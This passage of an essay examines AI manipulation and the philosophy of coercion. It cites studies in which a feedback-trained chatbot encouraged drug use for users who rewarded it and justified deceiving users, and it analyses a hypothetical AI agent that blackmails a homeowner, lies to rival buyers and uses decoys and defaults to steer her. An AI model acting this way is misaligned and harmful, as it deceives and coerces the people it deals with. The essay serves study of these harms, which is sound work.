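In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about urges such as taking drugs, and some rated it highly when it encouraged them to act on those urges. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to encourage those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. Its advice depended on who would reward it, although the drug was equally dangerous for everyone.

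The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the lying, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful advice in the therapy task, yet it improved the model's scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning, it usually justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being, and was quite often willing to deceive her for her own good. Williams and colleagues warn that written reasoning may not show what produced a reply, so it can't establish whether the model intended to manipulate anyone.

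The experiment used only simulated users, some of which the researchers designed to reward bad replies. It therefore shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often it does so in products people use.

### Measuring manipulation with real people

Google DeepMind has since run nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, reported in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). Participants gave their view on a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some then discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns before giving their view again. The researchers had secretly told the model which side to argue for. For one group they also told it to use manipulative tactics, and for another they told it not to deceive people or invent facts. A third group read one-sided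 information cards instead.

The table gives the share of people who switched sides, among those who began on the opposite side from the model or the cards.

| Topic | Information cards | Model with a secret goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The model also affected what people did. In the investment studies, about 60% of those who had talked to the model staked part of a small bonus on their chosen strategy, compared with 52% of those who had read the cards.

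A second language model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one of them in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had told the first model to manipulate people, and in 8.8% when they had given it only a secret goal. The extra tactics didn't reliably change more minds. Health was the only topic on which the two groups who talked to the first model clearly differed in how many people switched sides. Participants who received appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to adopt the model's position. This doesn't prove that such appeals backfire, because the model may have used them when people were already resisting.

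The 8.8% figure depends heavily on what counts as manipulation. The researchers assigned the model a side, so even a reply with none of the eight tactics may resemble Dana's selected data. On Klenk's account, far more than 8.8% of the replies might be manipulative. The cards were also one-sided, so the studies compare two ways of presenting a biased case, not manipulation with balanced information.

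In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, a summary for Google DeepMind, King (2026) contrasts a model that gives someone facts that help her make a good decision about her health with one that frightens her into a bad decision. This contrast leaves out cases where selected facts lead to a bad choice or fear leads to a good one. Akbulut and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring the tactics separately from their effects. King also cautions that behaviour in these studies may not predict behaviour outside them.

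Detecting the tactics was itself difficult. The second model was right on about 95% of clear examples, but it matched human labels on only 57% of a set weighted towards difficult ones. When experts reviewed a small number of the difficult replies, they agreed only weakly with the model (0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and agreed with ordinary people no more than chance would predict.

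In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would argue for extreme positions on subjects such as radicalisation. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. A model that refuses to recruit extremists could still show Dana only three figures out of ten. Researchers could test for this by giving a model the same client and sales target in a good market and a bad one, and checking whether its advice changed.

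## What makes a proposal a threat?

The agent's threat to publish Dana's private messages may be honest, so what makes it wrong need not be falsehood or bad evidence. Since 1969, most philosophers of coercion have instead compared such a proposal with the hearer's situation without it.

### Nozick's conditions

Robert Nozick began this approach with his article "Coercion". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version, one person coerces another out of an act if he aims to stop her and tells her that, if she acts, he will bring about a consequence that makes acting less desirable to her than not acting. She must also find this credible and refrain partly to make the consequence less likely. The conditions are meant to cover coercing people into acts as well, as when Dana's agent wants to stop her from keeping the flat.

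*Coercion: Nozick* (2026), a university ethics handout, goes through the cases behind Nozick's full list of conditions for coercion. Nozick requires the person to comply in order to avoid the threatened consequence, which excludes someone who obeys only because she would hate to upset the man who made the threat. He also requires that the consequence leave her worse off. "If you say another word, I'll turn my hearing aid off" may silence a speaker, but she would lose nothing by talking on. The coercer doesn't have to want her to comply, as long as he chose the consequence partly because it makes refusing worse for her. A robber who has bet that his victim will refuse, and hopes she does, still coerces her if she hands over the money.

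On this account, a threat coerces only if it succeeds, even if it is a bluff, as when the robber threatened Hilda with an empty gun. If the agent threatened a hundred people like Dana, it would coerce the 95 who sold and only attempt to coerce the five who didn't, although the two groups might differ only in their mood that day. Some writers therefore call the attempt "coercive" and reserve "coercion" for attempts that succeed.

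In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, Scott Anderson points out that an ordinary bookseller could meet every condition that Nozick places on the coercer. To make a customer pay his new, higher price, the bookseller tells her that she will go without a first edition of *On Liberty* unless she pays it. These conditions don't distinguish him from a robber unless we already know what a threat is.

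### Splitting a proposal in two

Threats and offers have the same form: "I will do this if, and only if, you do that." A robber in an alley could say "your money or your life", and so could a company selling a life-saving drug. We can tell the two apart by splitting a proposal into two conditional statements, one for each thing the hearer might do, and comparing the outcome she likes less with a baseline. If that outcome is worse for her than the baseline, the proposal is a threat. Otherwise it is an offer.

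| Who makes the proposal | The less welcome half | What normally happens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robber | If she keeps her valuables, he harms her | She keeps them and nobody harms her | Threat |
| Travel salesman | If she doesn't pay, she gets no holiday | People who haven't paid get no holiday | Offer |
| Dana's agent | If she keeps the flat, it publishes her messages | She keeps it and her messages stay private | Threat |

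The message would still be a threat if it had only a 5% chance of working, rather than the 95% in the agent's response model. It would also still be a threat if the agent promised Dana £5,000 for selling. Philosophers call this combination a "throffer", which leaves her better off than the baseline if she complies and worse off if she refuses. The method counts throffers as threats because it uses only the outcome if she refuses.

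We need a baseline to distinguish threats from offers because both can change the relative value of a person's options by the same amount. Suppose selling her flat is worth *s* pounds to Dana and keeping it is worth *k*. The agent could offer her an extra £10,000 for selling, making her options worth *s* + 10,000 and *k*. Or it could threaten to do £10,000 of damage to her car if she keeps the flat, making them worth *s* and *k* − 10,000. Both proposals shift the gap between selling and keeping by £10,000, so a response model that depended only on the gap would predict the same probability of a sale. But compared with what her options were worth before the agent spoke, the offer can only raise the value of her best option, while the threat can only lower it.

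### A beating that everyone expects

Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". "Expected" can mean likely or morally required, so the baseline can be predictive (what was likely to happen) or moralised (how people ought to treat the person). Both baselines give the same result for the robber and for the salesman, but Nozick described a case in which they give different results.

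Suppose a slave owner who regularly beats his slave proposes to spare him that day's beating if he performs some task, and to beat him as usual if he doesn't. This leaves the slave no worse off than usual, so the proposal is an offer on the predictive baseline. It is a threat on the moralised baseline, because nobody should be beating him at all. Most people would say that he performs the task under coercion, which favours the moralised baseline.

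A better forecast makes the predictive baseline more exact, but it doesn't solve the problem here. The slave may think he has an even chance of escaping today's beating, while an excellent forecaster knows that the owner will carry it out. The more certain the beating is, the more clearly the proposal counts as an offer, so on this view an owner could make his proposals less threatening by beating the slave more reliably. If the forecaster instead knows that the owner will be too ill to lift the whip, the same proposal counts as a threat. It seems wrong for the slave's complaint against the owner to depend on the owner's health.

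Nozick suggested that when the two baselines differ, we should use the one the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer the moral baseline, so the rule correctly counts the proposal as a threat. In Nozick's other case, a dealer who regularly sells drugs to an addict says he will stop unless the addict beats somebody up. The dealer has no duty to supply drugs, but the addict prefers the predictive baseline, on which he buys them as usual, so this too is a threat. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* objects that Nozick shifts between frameworks. The ethics handout raises a simpler objection. Suppose a shop has sold bread at one price for a year and then raises it sharply. Its customers expected and preferred the old price, so the rule would count the new price as a threat, when it is only a worse offer.

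Michael Gorr asked why the recipient's preferences should matter only when the other two baselines disagree, and proposed letting them decide every case. But people can want almost anything. If workers would like to be paid for doing nothing, then by this standard a warning that idlers will lose their jobs is a coercive threat. Gorr tried to limit which preferences count, for instance by excluding preferences about what the other person fails to do, so that a shopkeeper doesn't coerce people by failing to give his goods away. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he accepted that if Jones strongly disapproves of Smith's television watching, and Smith offers to give it up for a fee, Smith is coercing Jones. Better prediction doesn't help here either, because we could know exactly what Jones wants without knowing whether he is entitled to it.

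According to *Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026), a handout from the same course, Harry Frankfurt tried using what would have happened if the proposer had not intervened at all as the baseline. This baseline involves neither habit nor preference. The robber makes a threat because his victim would have walked home with her purse if he hadn't intervened. The merchant who has raised his prices makes an offer, if a poor one, because without him his customers couldn't buy from him at any price. Frankfurt treated the drug dealer separately. Refusing someone a benefit can amount to a threat if she can't readily get it elsewhere, needs it to avoid a serious decline in her welfare, and faces an unfair or improper price for it.

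The word "unfair" reintroduces a moral judgement. The slave case also shows that we have to decide what to subtract. If we subtract only the owner's proposal, the beating remains and the proposal is an offer, but if we subtract the owner, there is no beating and the proposal is a threat. A perfect forecaster could work out both histories but could not tell from them which comparison is right.

### What other people owe her

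The most influential moralised account is Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987), which draws on American court decisions about contracts, plea bargains, blackmail and medical consent. Wertheimer's test has two parts. First, the proposer must indicate that if the recipient refuses, he will make her worse off than she ought to be, usually by violating her rights. Second, she must have no reasonable choice but to yield. The second part excludes wrongful threats that are too trivial to coerce. Whether a choice is reasonable also depends on what the coercer demands. A threatened beating may leave someone no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but we might not say the same if the demand were to commit murder.

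Dana's case probably passes the first part, since she has a right to keep her messages private. Whether it passes the second depends on what the messages contain and what she would lose by selling. The agent's 95% figure doesn't settle either question. A threat to reveal her age might work just as often if she were vain enough, but most of us would say she could reasonably refuse.

Garnett (2018), in *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad*, gives a pair of cases that favour this approach. In each, someone urgently needs a medicine, and a pharmacist will not hand it over without $50. The first pharmacist is private, and $50 is a fair price that the customer can easily afford. The state pays the second pharmacist to give the medicine out free, so the $50 is a kickback. Both customers pay, but only the second could justly demand the money back. The customers' options and the chance that they pay might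 be identical, so a forecaster who knew nothing else would have no reason to separate the cases. They differ because the second customer already had a right to the medicine. Other differences, such as the terms of the pharmacist's employment, matter because they give the customer that right.

No advance in forecasting can undermine a moralised baseline, because people don't lose their rights when somebody else learns exactly when those rights will be violated. The baseline does need a prior account of what people owe one another. Suppose a man in a boat demands a fortune to pull a drowning woman from the water, which he could do easily and safely. If she has a right to be rescued, he is threatening her. If she has none, he is making an offer. The concept of coercion can't settle which it is, so people who disagree about duties of rescue will also disagree about whether he coerces her. (An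 agent that can change what normally happens, or what options people have, raises further problems for any baseline.)

Justified coercion is also hard to describe on a moralised account. Anderson imagines a policeman who catches an armed robber in the act and orders him, at gunpoint, to let his victim go. The robber has no right to continue, so the order doesn't threaten to leave him worse off than he ought to be. On a moralised account, then, the policeman doesn't seem to be coercing him. Anderson thinks we need a word for the technique that applies whether or not the person using it is in the right. For example, a government may stop a private group from imposing its own taxes at gunpoint, even if the group would spend the money well. The natural explanation is that the group is using coercion, which only the state may do.

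Garnett answers that "coercion" stands for two concepts. The first is a kind of wrong that helps to determine whether an agreement binds, and for that purpose he accepts the moralised account. The second is subjection to another's will, which is bad for the person subjected. He describes someone powerfully in love whose partner threatens to leave unless he cuts ties with his religious community. Nobody has a right to another person's love, so on the moralised account there is no coercion, but many people feel that the lover is coerced. Garnett can say that the partner violates no right and that the lover's life still goes worse for being under the partner's control. This distinction seems sensible, and it means that we should ask what a judgement of coercion is for before choosing a baseline.

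### Threatening to do what one may do

Blackmail is a problem for moralised baselines even when the question is whether someone has done wrong. *Blackmail* (Berman 2011) defines it as a wrongful conditional threat to do something permissible. In the paper's main example, an acquaintance discovers that a husband is having an affair and demands $10,000 not to tell the wife. Most people think the acquaintance may tell her but may not demand the money. If telling her is permissible, the husband has no right to the acquaintance's silence, and carrying out the threat wouldn't leave him worse off than he ought to be.

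Publishing Dana's private messages is probably wrong in itself, so her agent's threat is what Berman calls extortion. Suppose instead that the agent threatens to tell her husband about her affair unless she sells, and that telling him would not be wrong. That threat would be blackmail in Berman's sense.

The predictive baseline does better here. The agent wants only the flat, and telling the husband wouldn't get it, so without the chance of a bargain the husband would probably never have heard. Dana's less welcome outcome is worse than that, so the proposal is a threat. But suppose a spiteful neighbour was going to tell the husband anyway, and offers to keep quiet for money. On the same baseline, the neighbour's proposal is an offer. This may be the wrong result, since the neighbour is selling Dana relief from a harm he was about to cause.

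Scott Altman uses a similar comparison to supplement the moral baseline. He asks what the proposer would have done if bargaining had been impossible. If the proposer would then have handed over the benefit anyway, or left the recipient unharmed, and this was important to the recipient, Altman considers the proposal coercive. Berman replies with the example of a man who is about to take an old lawnmower to the dump when a well-known collector walks up. The man would have given it away if he couldn't sell it, but he asks for $100. Even if the collector has spent a lifetime looking for this model, which would make it important to him, asking for the money doesn't seem to coerce him. A forecaster could confidently predict that the man would have given the lawnmower away, but that doesn't give the collector a right to have it for free.

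Some writers accept that there is nothing to explain about blackmail. Joel Feinberg concluded that demanding money to conceal an affair is neither immoral nor properly a crime, because the blackmailer is free to reveal the affair or not. Dominiak and Wysocki (2026), in *Libertarianism and the Paradox of Blackmail*, report that the libertarians Murray Rothbard and Walter Block would legalise blackmail but still forbid extortion. Those who doubt this can look for the fault in what the blackmailer does instead of in how his victim's position changes.

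### Looking at the coercer

Berman's own view begins with the principle that if it would be wrong to do something, it is ordinarily wrong to threaten to do it. White (2017) gives an example in *On the Moral Objection to Coercion*. A supervisor may threaten to fire an employee unless his reports are in by the end of the day, but she may not threaten to slash his tyres. Losing his job would be much worse for him, and the threat of it is harder to resist, so a response model might well give it the higher probability of success, even though only the threat to his tyres is wrongful.

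Berman has to explain how blackmail can be wrong if disclosure isn't. He argues that whether a disclosure is wrong can depend on what the person believes when he makes it. Before knowingly causing harm, a person should think it through properly and reasonably conclude that it is justified. The blackmailer's offer is evidence that he hasn't done this, because if he seriously believed that the wife ought to know, he would be unlikely to sell his silence. So it would probably be wrong for him to tell her, even though somebody else could do so with good reason, and it is also wrong for him to threaten to tell her. Berman accepts that the inference can fail for an unusual blackmailer. It is easier to draw for an agent that cares only about the sale, because its calculations don't include whether Dana's husband ought to know.

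This account handles blackmail well, but it has trouble with bluffs. Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, objects that a believable bluff is likely to be worse than a false warning of harm from some other source, and wrong in a different way. A bluffer may not intend to do the wrongful act, so the act's wrongness doesn't readily explain how he has wronged the person who believed him.

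Grant Lamond argues that coercive threats are distinctive because the coercer proposes to do something on the grounds that the recipient doesn't want it. This fits the agent exactly. If Dana were proud of her affair, the agent would lose interest in exposing it and look for something else she feared. Lamond's account also fits ordinary blackmail, whether or not the disclosure is permissible, and it covers the policeman, since Lamond allows that coercion is often easy to justify.

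The difficulty for Lamond's account is that deliberately disadvantaging someone may not always call for a justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who arranges for a social rival to sit between two bores at dinner. This is unkind, but it violates no right, and threatening to do it hardly seems to need a special defence. A coach who makes late players run laps also chooses laps because the players dislike them. Lamond's account describes what threats have in common better than it explains why some are serious wrongs.

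White argues that a threat is wrong because it shifts responsibility to the victim. It is a mugger's job to make sure that she doesn't shoot people. When she says she will shoot you unless you hand over your wallet, she refuses that job and leaves it to you. She is still to blame if she fires, but you now have to act so that she behaves as she should. This also explains why it is wrong for an author to threaten to burn the only copy of his own book unless somebody agrees to a date. He may burn it, but it is his job, not the other person's, to keep himself from doing something so foolish.

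The blackmailer gives up a different responsibility, which is the duty of anyone considering exposing an affair to judge whether the harm to the marriage is justified. By naming a price, he lets the answer depend on whether his victim will pay. White supports this with a variation in which the blackmailer threatens to tell the spouse unless the unfaithful partner confesses. The information and the threatened act are the same, but this demand seems much less objectionable. White's explanation is that the demand for a confession, unlike a demand for cash, is consistent with a serious judgement that the spouse should know. Lamond's account doesn't separate the two cases as easily, since in both the blackmailer threatens exposure precisely because it is unwelcome.

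An agent that models people as mechanisms might describe the blackmail as one more fact about Dana's circumstances: if she keeps the flat, her husband will find out, and she is free to respond as she thinks best. From her side that is accurate. White argues that a coercer can't honestly describe the situation this way, because what happens after a refusal is still up to him. The agent can predict its own disclosure as reliably as it predicts the weather, but it controls whether the disclosure happens. White's account is still a moral one, because it needs a view about who is responsible for what. He also reserves "coercion" for threats that are presumptively wrong, so his account doesn't describe what Anderson's policeman does.

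Anderson's own account avoids moral premises. He identifies coercion with using power to enforce one's decisions about what somebody else does. He starts by asking why threats work at all. Once Dana has refused, exposing her would take the agent some trouble and wouldn't get it the flat. A rational agent wouldn't bother, and if Dana knew that, she could ignore the threat. Threats work, Anderson argues, when the coercer can hurt the victim badly with little trouble to himself, or has a reputation to protect. An agent dealing with ten thousand owners has both advantages, because exposing one owner takes little effort and makes its threats to the others more credible.

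Anderson also objects to treating a threat as a fixed dilemma, like a fork in the road with an avalanche on one side. Coercers choose their victims, look for weaknesses, and raise the stakes if the first threat fails, and giving in may strengthen them for next time. Better forecasts would help coercers with all of this, so on his account they can add to a coercer's power. On the predictive baseline, they only specify more precisely what the victim could have expected.

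Blackmail is a harder case for him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he models enforcement on the use of force, violence and threats of them to constrain, disable or harm people, or to undermine their ability to act. Exposing an affair can harm someone, but the blackmailer may need only a phone call to do it. If threatening that kind of harm counts as coercion, it becomes harder to exclude an employer who threatens to fire someone, since losing a job can harm a person more than having a secret exposed. If it doesn't count, the agent that threatens to call Dana's husband isn't coercing her, even if she is certain to sell.

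## What if the proposer also sets the baseline and the options?

Dana's agent can get the effect of a threat without making one. Suppose Dana has decided to move, and three buyers would each pay about £300,000 for her flat. The agent could threaten to drive them away unless she sells to it for £240,000. Or it could first drive them away by telling them the flat has been sold, and then offer her £240,000. Either way, Dana can take the £240,000 or have no buyer. But in the second case, the agent doesn't propose to do anything to her if she refuses. Compared with her situation just before the proposal, the proposal can only help her, so it looks like an offer. An agent can therefore get around a rule against threats by doing the damage before it makes its proposal.

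### Zimmerman's island

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an employer on an island offers a destitute man a job that pays just enough to keep him alive. The man can't look for better work on the mainland because the employer stops people from building boats. The job is better than starving, so on the predictive baseline the proposal is an offer.

The case illustrates a view that Zimmerman developed in *Coercive wage offers* (1981) to decide whether employers coerce workers who must choose between a badly paid job and starvation. Nozick thought they don't, because they act within their rights, but Zimmerman wanted a test that didn't mention rights. According to *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?*, his test counts an offer as coercive if the person would strongly prefer to have started from a different, feasible situation that the proposer actively prevents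 her from being in. The test compares her situation with what would have happened without the proposer's interference.

In Zimmerman's example, a factory owner kidnaps a man, leaves him on an island beach, and the next day offers him a job much worse than those on the mainland. This offer is coercive. If the owner of the island's only other factory makes the same offer first, he exploits the man's plight but doesn't coerce him. Zimmerman can also explain why the slave in Nozick's case acts under coercion. The slave's owner makes a genuine offer when he proposes to skip a beating, but he also prevents the slave from being free, which the slave would much prefer.

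The legal philosopher Larry Alexander objected in 1983 that it is hard, without appealing to rights, to distinguish preventing something from failing to provide it. The second factory owner has money and transport that could get the man home, and by withholding them he also keeps the man on the island. If we say that he merely fails to help because the money is his, we are appealing to property rights. Dana's case raises the same difficulty. Suppose the agent didn't lie to her three buyers but sold them better flats at lower prices, intending to leave her with no other buyer. It would still have actively prevented the situation she prefers, yet most people would call this competition, and the obvious difference is that the lies were wrong.

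Another reply to Zimmerman is that the earlier interference is coercive and the offer is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that the dispute may then be mostly verbal. The reply works well for the island, since stopping people from building boats probably takes force. It works less well for Dana, because the agent lied to three strangers but used no force and said nothing to her until it made its offer. If neither the lies nor the offer coerced her, then nobody did, even though the agent got the flat on the terms a successful threat would have produced.

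Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Self* (1986) suggests getting round the problem by asking what exactly the person consented to. Feinberg imagines a chemical company whose waste endangers a neighbourhood and ruins the resale value of its houses. The company then offers the owners a paltry sum, take it or leave it. Given their situation, they may accept voluntarily, but they never agreed to be put in that situation, so their acceptance is no defence for what the company did as a whole. If a salvage dealer who had nothing to do with the waste made the same offer, Feinberg thinks the owners' consent would often be valid, however heartless the dealer was. He is willing to call both offers coercive but doesn't think the word matters much. Dana agreed to a price when she had no other buyers, but she didn't agree to the lies that drove the other buyers away. That seems a good enough reason to let her out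 of the sale, whichever step one calls coercion.

### Control of the switches

Feinberg pictures a person's options as a railway network. A coercer gains control of the relevant "option-switches" and uses them to close off one combination of options. A gunman lets his victim keep her money or her life but closes the line to keeping both. Someone who makes an ordinary offer adds a new line. In Feinberg's main example, a millionaire will pay for the operation that a poor woman's child needs to survive, but only if she becomes his mistress. She keeps every option she had before and can now also save the child, though on a repugnant condition. Zimmerman's kidnapper first closes his victim's existing lines and then adds a single new one, to his factory.

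People often close options for others, as when someone buys a theatre ticket and no one else can have that seat. Dana's agent, unlike the theatregoer, closes lines in order to steer her down a particular one. With a good response model, it can also predict which lines are worth closing. If Dana would have sold to only one of her three buyers, the agent can turn that buyer away and leave the other two, and an observer would still think she had plenty of choice.

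The agent can influence her through the set of options in other ways, too, and some of them don't close anything.

| Technique | What the agent might do | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Removing an option | Turn away another buyer | What Dana can get |
| Adding a decoy | Make a second bid, slightly worse than its first | What she compares the first bid with |
| Setting a default | Write a contract that renews unless she cancels | What happens if she does nothing |
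| Ordering the choices | List its own bid at the top | What she notices first |
| Making a benefit habitual | Pay her service charge for a year, then continue only if she sells | What she expects and relies on |

### How well decoys and defaults work

A decoy is an option meant to make another option, the target, look good. It is clearly worse than the target but not clearly worse than the rest. *Deviations of rational choice* recounts a classic experiment by Simonson and Tversky, who offered one group either $6 or a nice pen, and 36% took the pen. A second group could also choose a plain pen. Only 2% did, but the share taking the nice pen rose to 46%. If the plain pen had drawn its few takers evenly from the other two options, about 35% would have taken the nice one. A response model that gave each option a fixed value would miss this effect, because the value of the nice pen depends on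 the other options.

Later attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. According to Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, two teams found decoy effects only in artificial experiments that described the options with numbers. A test with real films found no effect. But Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, found a robust effect in all their conditions, though it varied with the order of the options and with whether people saw numbers or graphics. (In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan of a study before the researchers have any results.) According to *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, some attempts may have failed because the decoy has to be visibly worse than the target but not visibly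 worse than the target's rival. People may disagree about which films are worse than others.

Devine and colleagues looked for the effect in 3.6 million wine purchases from a British supermarket chain. They studied pairs of equally popular wines, one cheaper and the other better rated, and compared days and shops where the remaining wines made one or the other look like the better deal. Preferences shifted by roughly 1% towards the wine that looked better by comparison, and the size of the shift depended on how much wine the customer had bought before. Wines weren't assigned to shops at random, so other differences between the shops could have contributed. The effect is also far smaller than in the pen experiment. One decoy would rarely decide whether Dana sells, but a company that sent the same decoy to ten thousand owners might gain a hundred sales.

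An option's position can matter about as much as a decoy. *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction* (2024) estimated how both were related to people's responses to search results. On the study's scale, a decoy was associated with an increase of 0.36, and third place rather than first with a decrease of 0.43.

A default works through people who do nothing. Suppose the agent asks a hundred owners whether to renew its right to buy their flats. Twenty would say yes, fifty would say no, and thirty would never open the letter. The agent keeps twenty contracts if renewal requires a reply, and fifty if cancellation requires one. No owner has lost an option or changed her mind, and the thirty extra contracts aren't evidence of what those owners want. A default's effect therefore depends heavily on how many people fail to act, and an agent that could predict who would leave the letter unopened could use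 automatic renewal only for them.

Making a benefit habitual is different because it can turn a refusal to give into a threat. If the agent had offered at the start to pay Dana's service charge in return for the flat, she would have lost nothing by declining. After a year of free payments, she expects them to continue, so on the predictive baseline a proposal to stop them unless she sells is a threat. Nozick's dealer threatens his addict in the same way. But the agent can escape this result by stopping the payments, waiting until Dana no longer expects them, and then offering to start again. (Her wants may adjust as well as her expectations, which is a separate problem.)

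Of the five techniques, only removing an option directly takes away something she could have had. With a decoy, a default or a convenient order, she can still get every outcome she could get before, so comparing her outcomes with a baseline won't show anything wrong. Any objection to these techniques has to come from a theory of manipulation, as does the objection to the surgeon's choice between survival and fatality figures.

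### Someone has to set the options

The agent can defend its lists and defaults by arguing that some influence is unavoidable. A list must have some order, just as a cafeteria manager must put some food at eye level. The agent can then argue that it isn't wrong to choose the influence it prefers.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jones, who is riding to a job interview on a subway train so crowded that he can't help bumping into people. A rival for the job is standing by the door, and Jones deliberately bumps him out just as it closes to make him late. The fact that Jones couldn't avoid bumping into some people doesn't excuse him for bumping his rival on purpose.

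The example defeats the defence as a general argument, but it doesn't show that every deliberate arrangement is wrong. Jones harms his rival, while the cafeteria manager may be helping people eat as they would like to. If so, her justification is that she helps them, and the fact that something had to be at eye level adds very little. The defence also covers fewer techniques than it seems to, because nobody has to add a decoy or turn away a buyer.

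Even with a list, one can separate unavoidable influence from influence the agent chose. Suppose Dana has three bids, which the agent can list in six orders. Her chance of taking the agent's bid is 20% with two of the orders, 26% with another two and 32% with the last two. If the agent picked the order at random, her chance would average 26%. If it picks one of the two orders that most favor its bid, her chance is 32%. Some order was inevitable, but the agent's choice of order added six percentage points.

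### When nobody can say what would have happened otherwise

Zimmerman's test requires a description of the world without the proposer's interference. This is easy to give when an agent has lied to three buyers. It is much harder when the agent has run the main property website for twenty years, advised the banks on mortgages, and chosen much of what Dana reads. She may have bought this flat because of that influence. If the agent had never existed, another company might have built a similar system, or the whole market might be slower and prices lower. Her flat would have a different value in each case, and Zimmerman's test gives no way to choose between them. The agent's own forecasts might be the best available evidence, but the agent has an interest in the answer.

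One could subtract only the agent's interference with Dana's sale and leave the rest of history unchanged. This still works badly if the interference consists of many small acts. Suppose the agent makes a hundred adjustments to how its website displays her flat, and each lowers the price she can get by £600, so that it falls from £300,000 to £240,000. If we subtract any one of them, Dana is only £600 better off, which is hardly a situation she would strongly prefer. Under the test, she counts as coerced only if we subtract them all at once, and to do that we need a reason for counting these hundred adjustments and not the thousands of others the website makes every day.

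A regulator could avoid these calculations by comparing Dana's options with those she had on a fixed date before the agent became powerful. The agent can't change the past, so it could no longer improve its case by making her present situation worse. But the comparison becomes less useful every year, as prices change for reasons unrelated to the agent. Correcting for those changes means estimating what would have happened without the agent, which the fixed date was meant to avoid. A fixed date can also preserve an old injustice, as it would for Nozick's slave if he was already enslaved on that date.

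A rights-based baseline does not depend on the date or on what people have come to expect. If Dana has a right that others not lie to her buyers, it is the best of the three baselines for judging the £240,000 offer. But a pervasive agent could control a great deal without violating any right we now recognise. Dana has no obvious right, for example, to a high place on a website or to a market with more than one large buyer. New rights could fill some of these gaps, but somebody would have to argue for them on other grounds.

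The political philosopher Philip Pettit instead defines unfreedom in terms of power. He considers a person dominated, and therefore unfree, if someone else can interfere in her choices at will, without a check that she and others effectively control. The slave of a kind master is unfree even if the master never gives an order, because the master could give one at any time. To apply this idea to Dana, we need to know what the agent could do to her options now and who could stop it, but we don't need to imagine a world without the agent.

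The idea of domination suits the pervasive agent well, but it doesn't replace a theory of coercion. Dana is equally dominated whether the agent turns away her buyers or leaves them alone and sends her a fair bid, yet it seems to wrong her more in the first case. Joan McGregor's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia also describes, comes closer to judging particular acts without a baseline. She holds that a stronger party coerces a weaker one if the weaker party depends on the stronger, the stronger can influence whether the weaker suffers a serious harm, and the stronger takes advantage of this. If Dana must sell to pay for medical treatment and the agent is the only buyer, a very low bid could qualify. If she just wants a change, it probably wouldn't. It seems best to use rights to judge what the agent has done to her and domination to judge how much power it should have.

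### Taking one's business elsewhere

People's ability to leave a powerful agent is one check on its power. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) consider whether the people who choose an AI system's values coerce its users. In their example, an AI assistant refuses on principle to buy meat. They define coercive power as the power to restrict someone's freedom to act as she desires, which is broader than the power to threaten. Even so, they argue that the refusal doesn't coerce a user who can easily buy the meat herself or use an assistant with different values. She is like someone whose local supermarket sells only vegan food. That argument no longer holds if everyone has to shop through that assistant, by law or in practice. Steingrüber and Baum therefore recommend safeguards against AI monopolies and against systems whose values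 are too similar.

The second safeguard is as important as the first, because having several providers gives people no real alternative if they all refuse the same things. Feinberg discusses *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors*, in which a car's contract limited the manufacturer's liability to replacing defective parts. The buyer's wife was injured when the car crashed. The buyer could have gone to another manufacturer, but the others used the same terms, and the Supreme Court of New Jersey found for him.

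Being able to leave also protects people better against open refusals than against quiet steering. A user whose assistant won't buy meat knows what it has refused and can go elsewhere, but one whose assistant always lists the vegan dishes first may never think of leaving. An agent with a good response model could also exploit the time and trouble of switching. If these would cost a user £500, the agent could make its terms up to £500 worse before she had a financial reason to leave.

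Dana also can't rely on the argument about exit, because it concerns users and she isn't one. The agent is trying to buy her flat. She can refuse to deal with it, but she can't stop it from talking to her other buyers.

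## When is a forecast a warning and when is it a threat?

Dana's agent can tell her what will happen if she keeps the flat, and leave her to draw the conclusion, without saying that it will do anything to her. A friend might use the same words to help her. A speaker gives a warning when he says that something bad will follow from an act but doesn't bring it about to influence the hearer. This definition is easy to apply to a walker who points out a loose rock above a path, but much harder to apply when the speaker can decide whether the rock falls.

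### The employer who says the plant will close

Nozick discussed an employer who tells his workers that the plant will close if they vote for a union. The ethics handout *Coercion: Nozick* sets out four versions. The first employer would rather stay open, but commits himself to closing in order to frighten the workers. The second doesn't mind whether he closes, and announces that he will because it may deter them from voting for the union. Both are making threats. The third would rather close than deal with a union and tells the workers only so that they know, so he is giving a warning. The fourth would also rather close, but tells them in the hope of changing their votes.

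Nozick's view implies that the last employer is giving a warning too. He tells the workers about the closure to influence them, but he isn't closing the plant for that reason. Similarly, a teacher who tells a lazy student that he is going to fail hopes to make him work but would fail him anyway. The handout notes that critics may find this distinction unstable. But an agent like Dana's can give a warning only if the distinction holds, because it speaks only to make the sale. If that motive were enough to make a statement a threat, the agent would be threatening Dana when it truthfully told her that her roof was about to leak.

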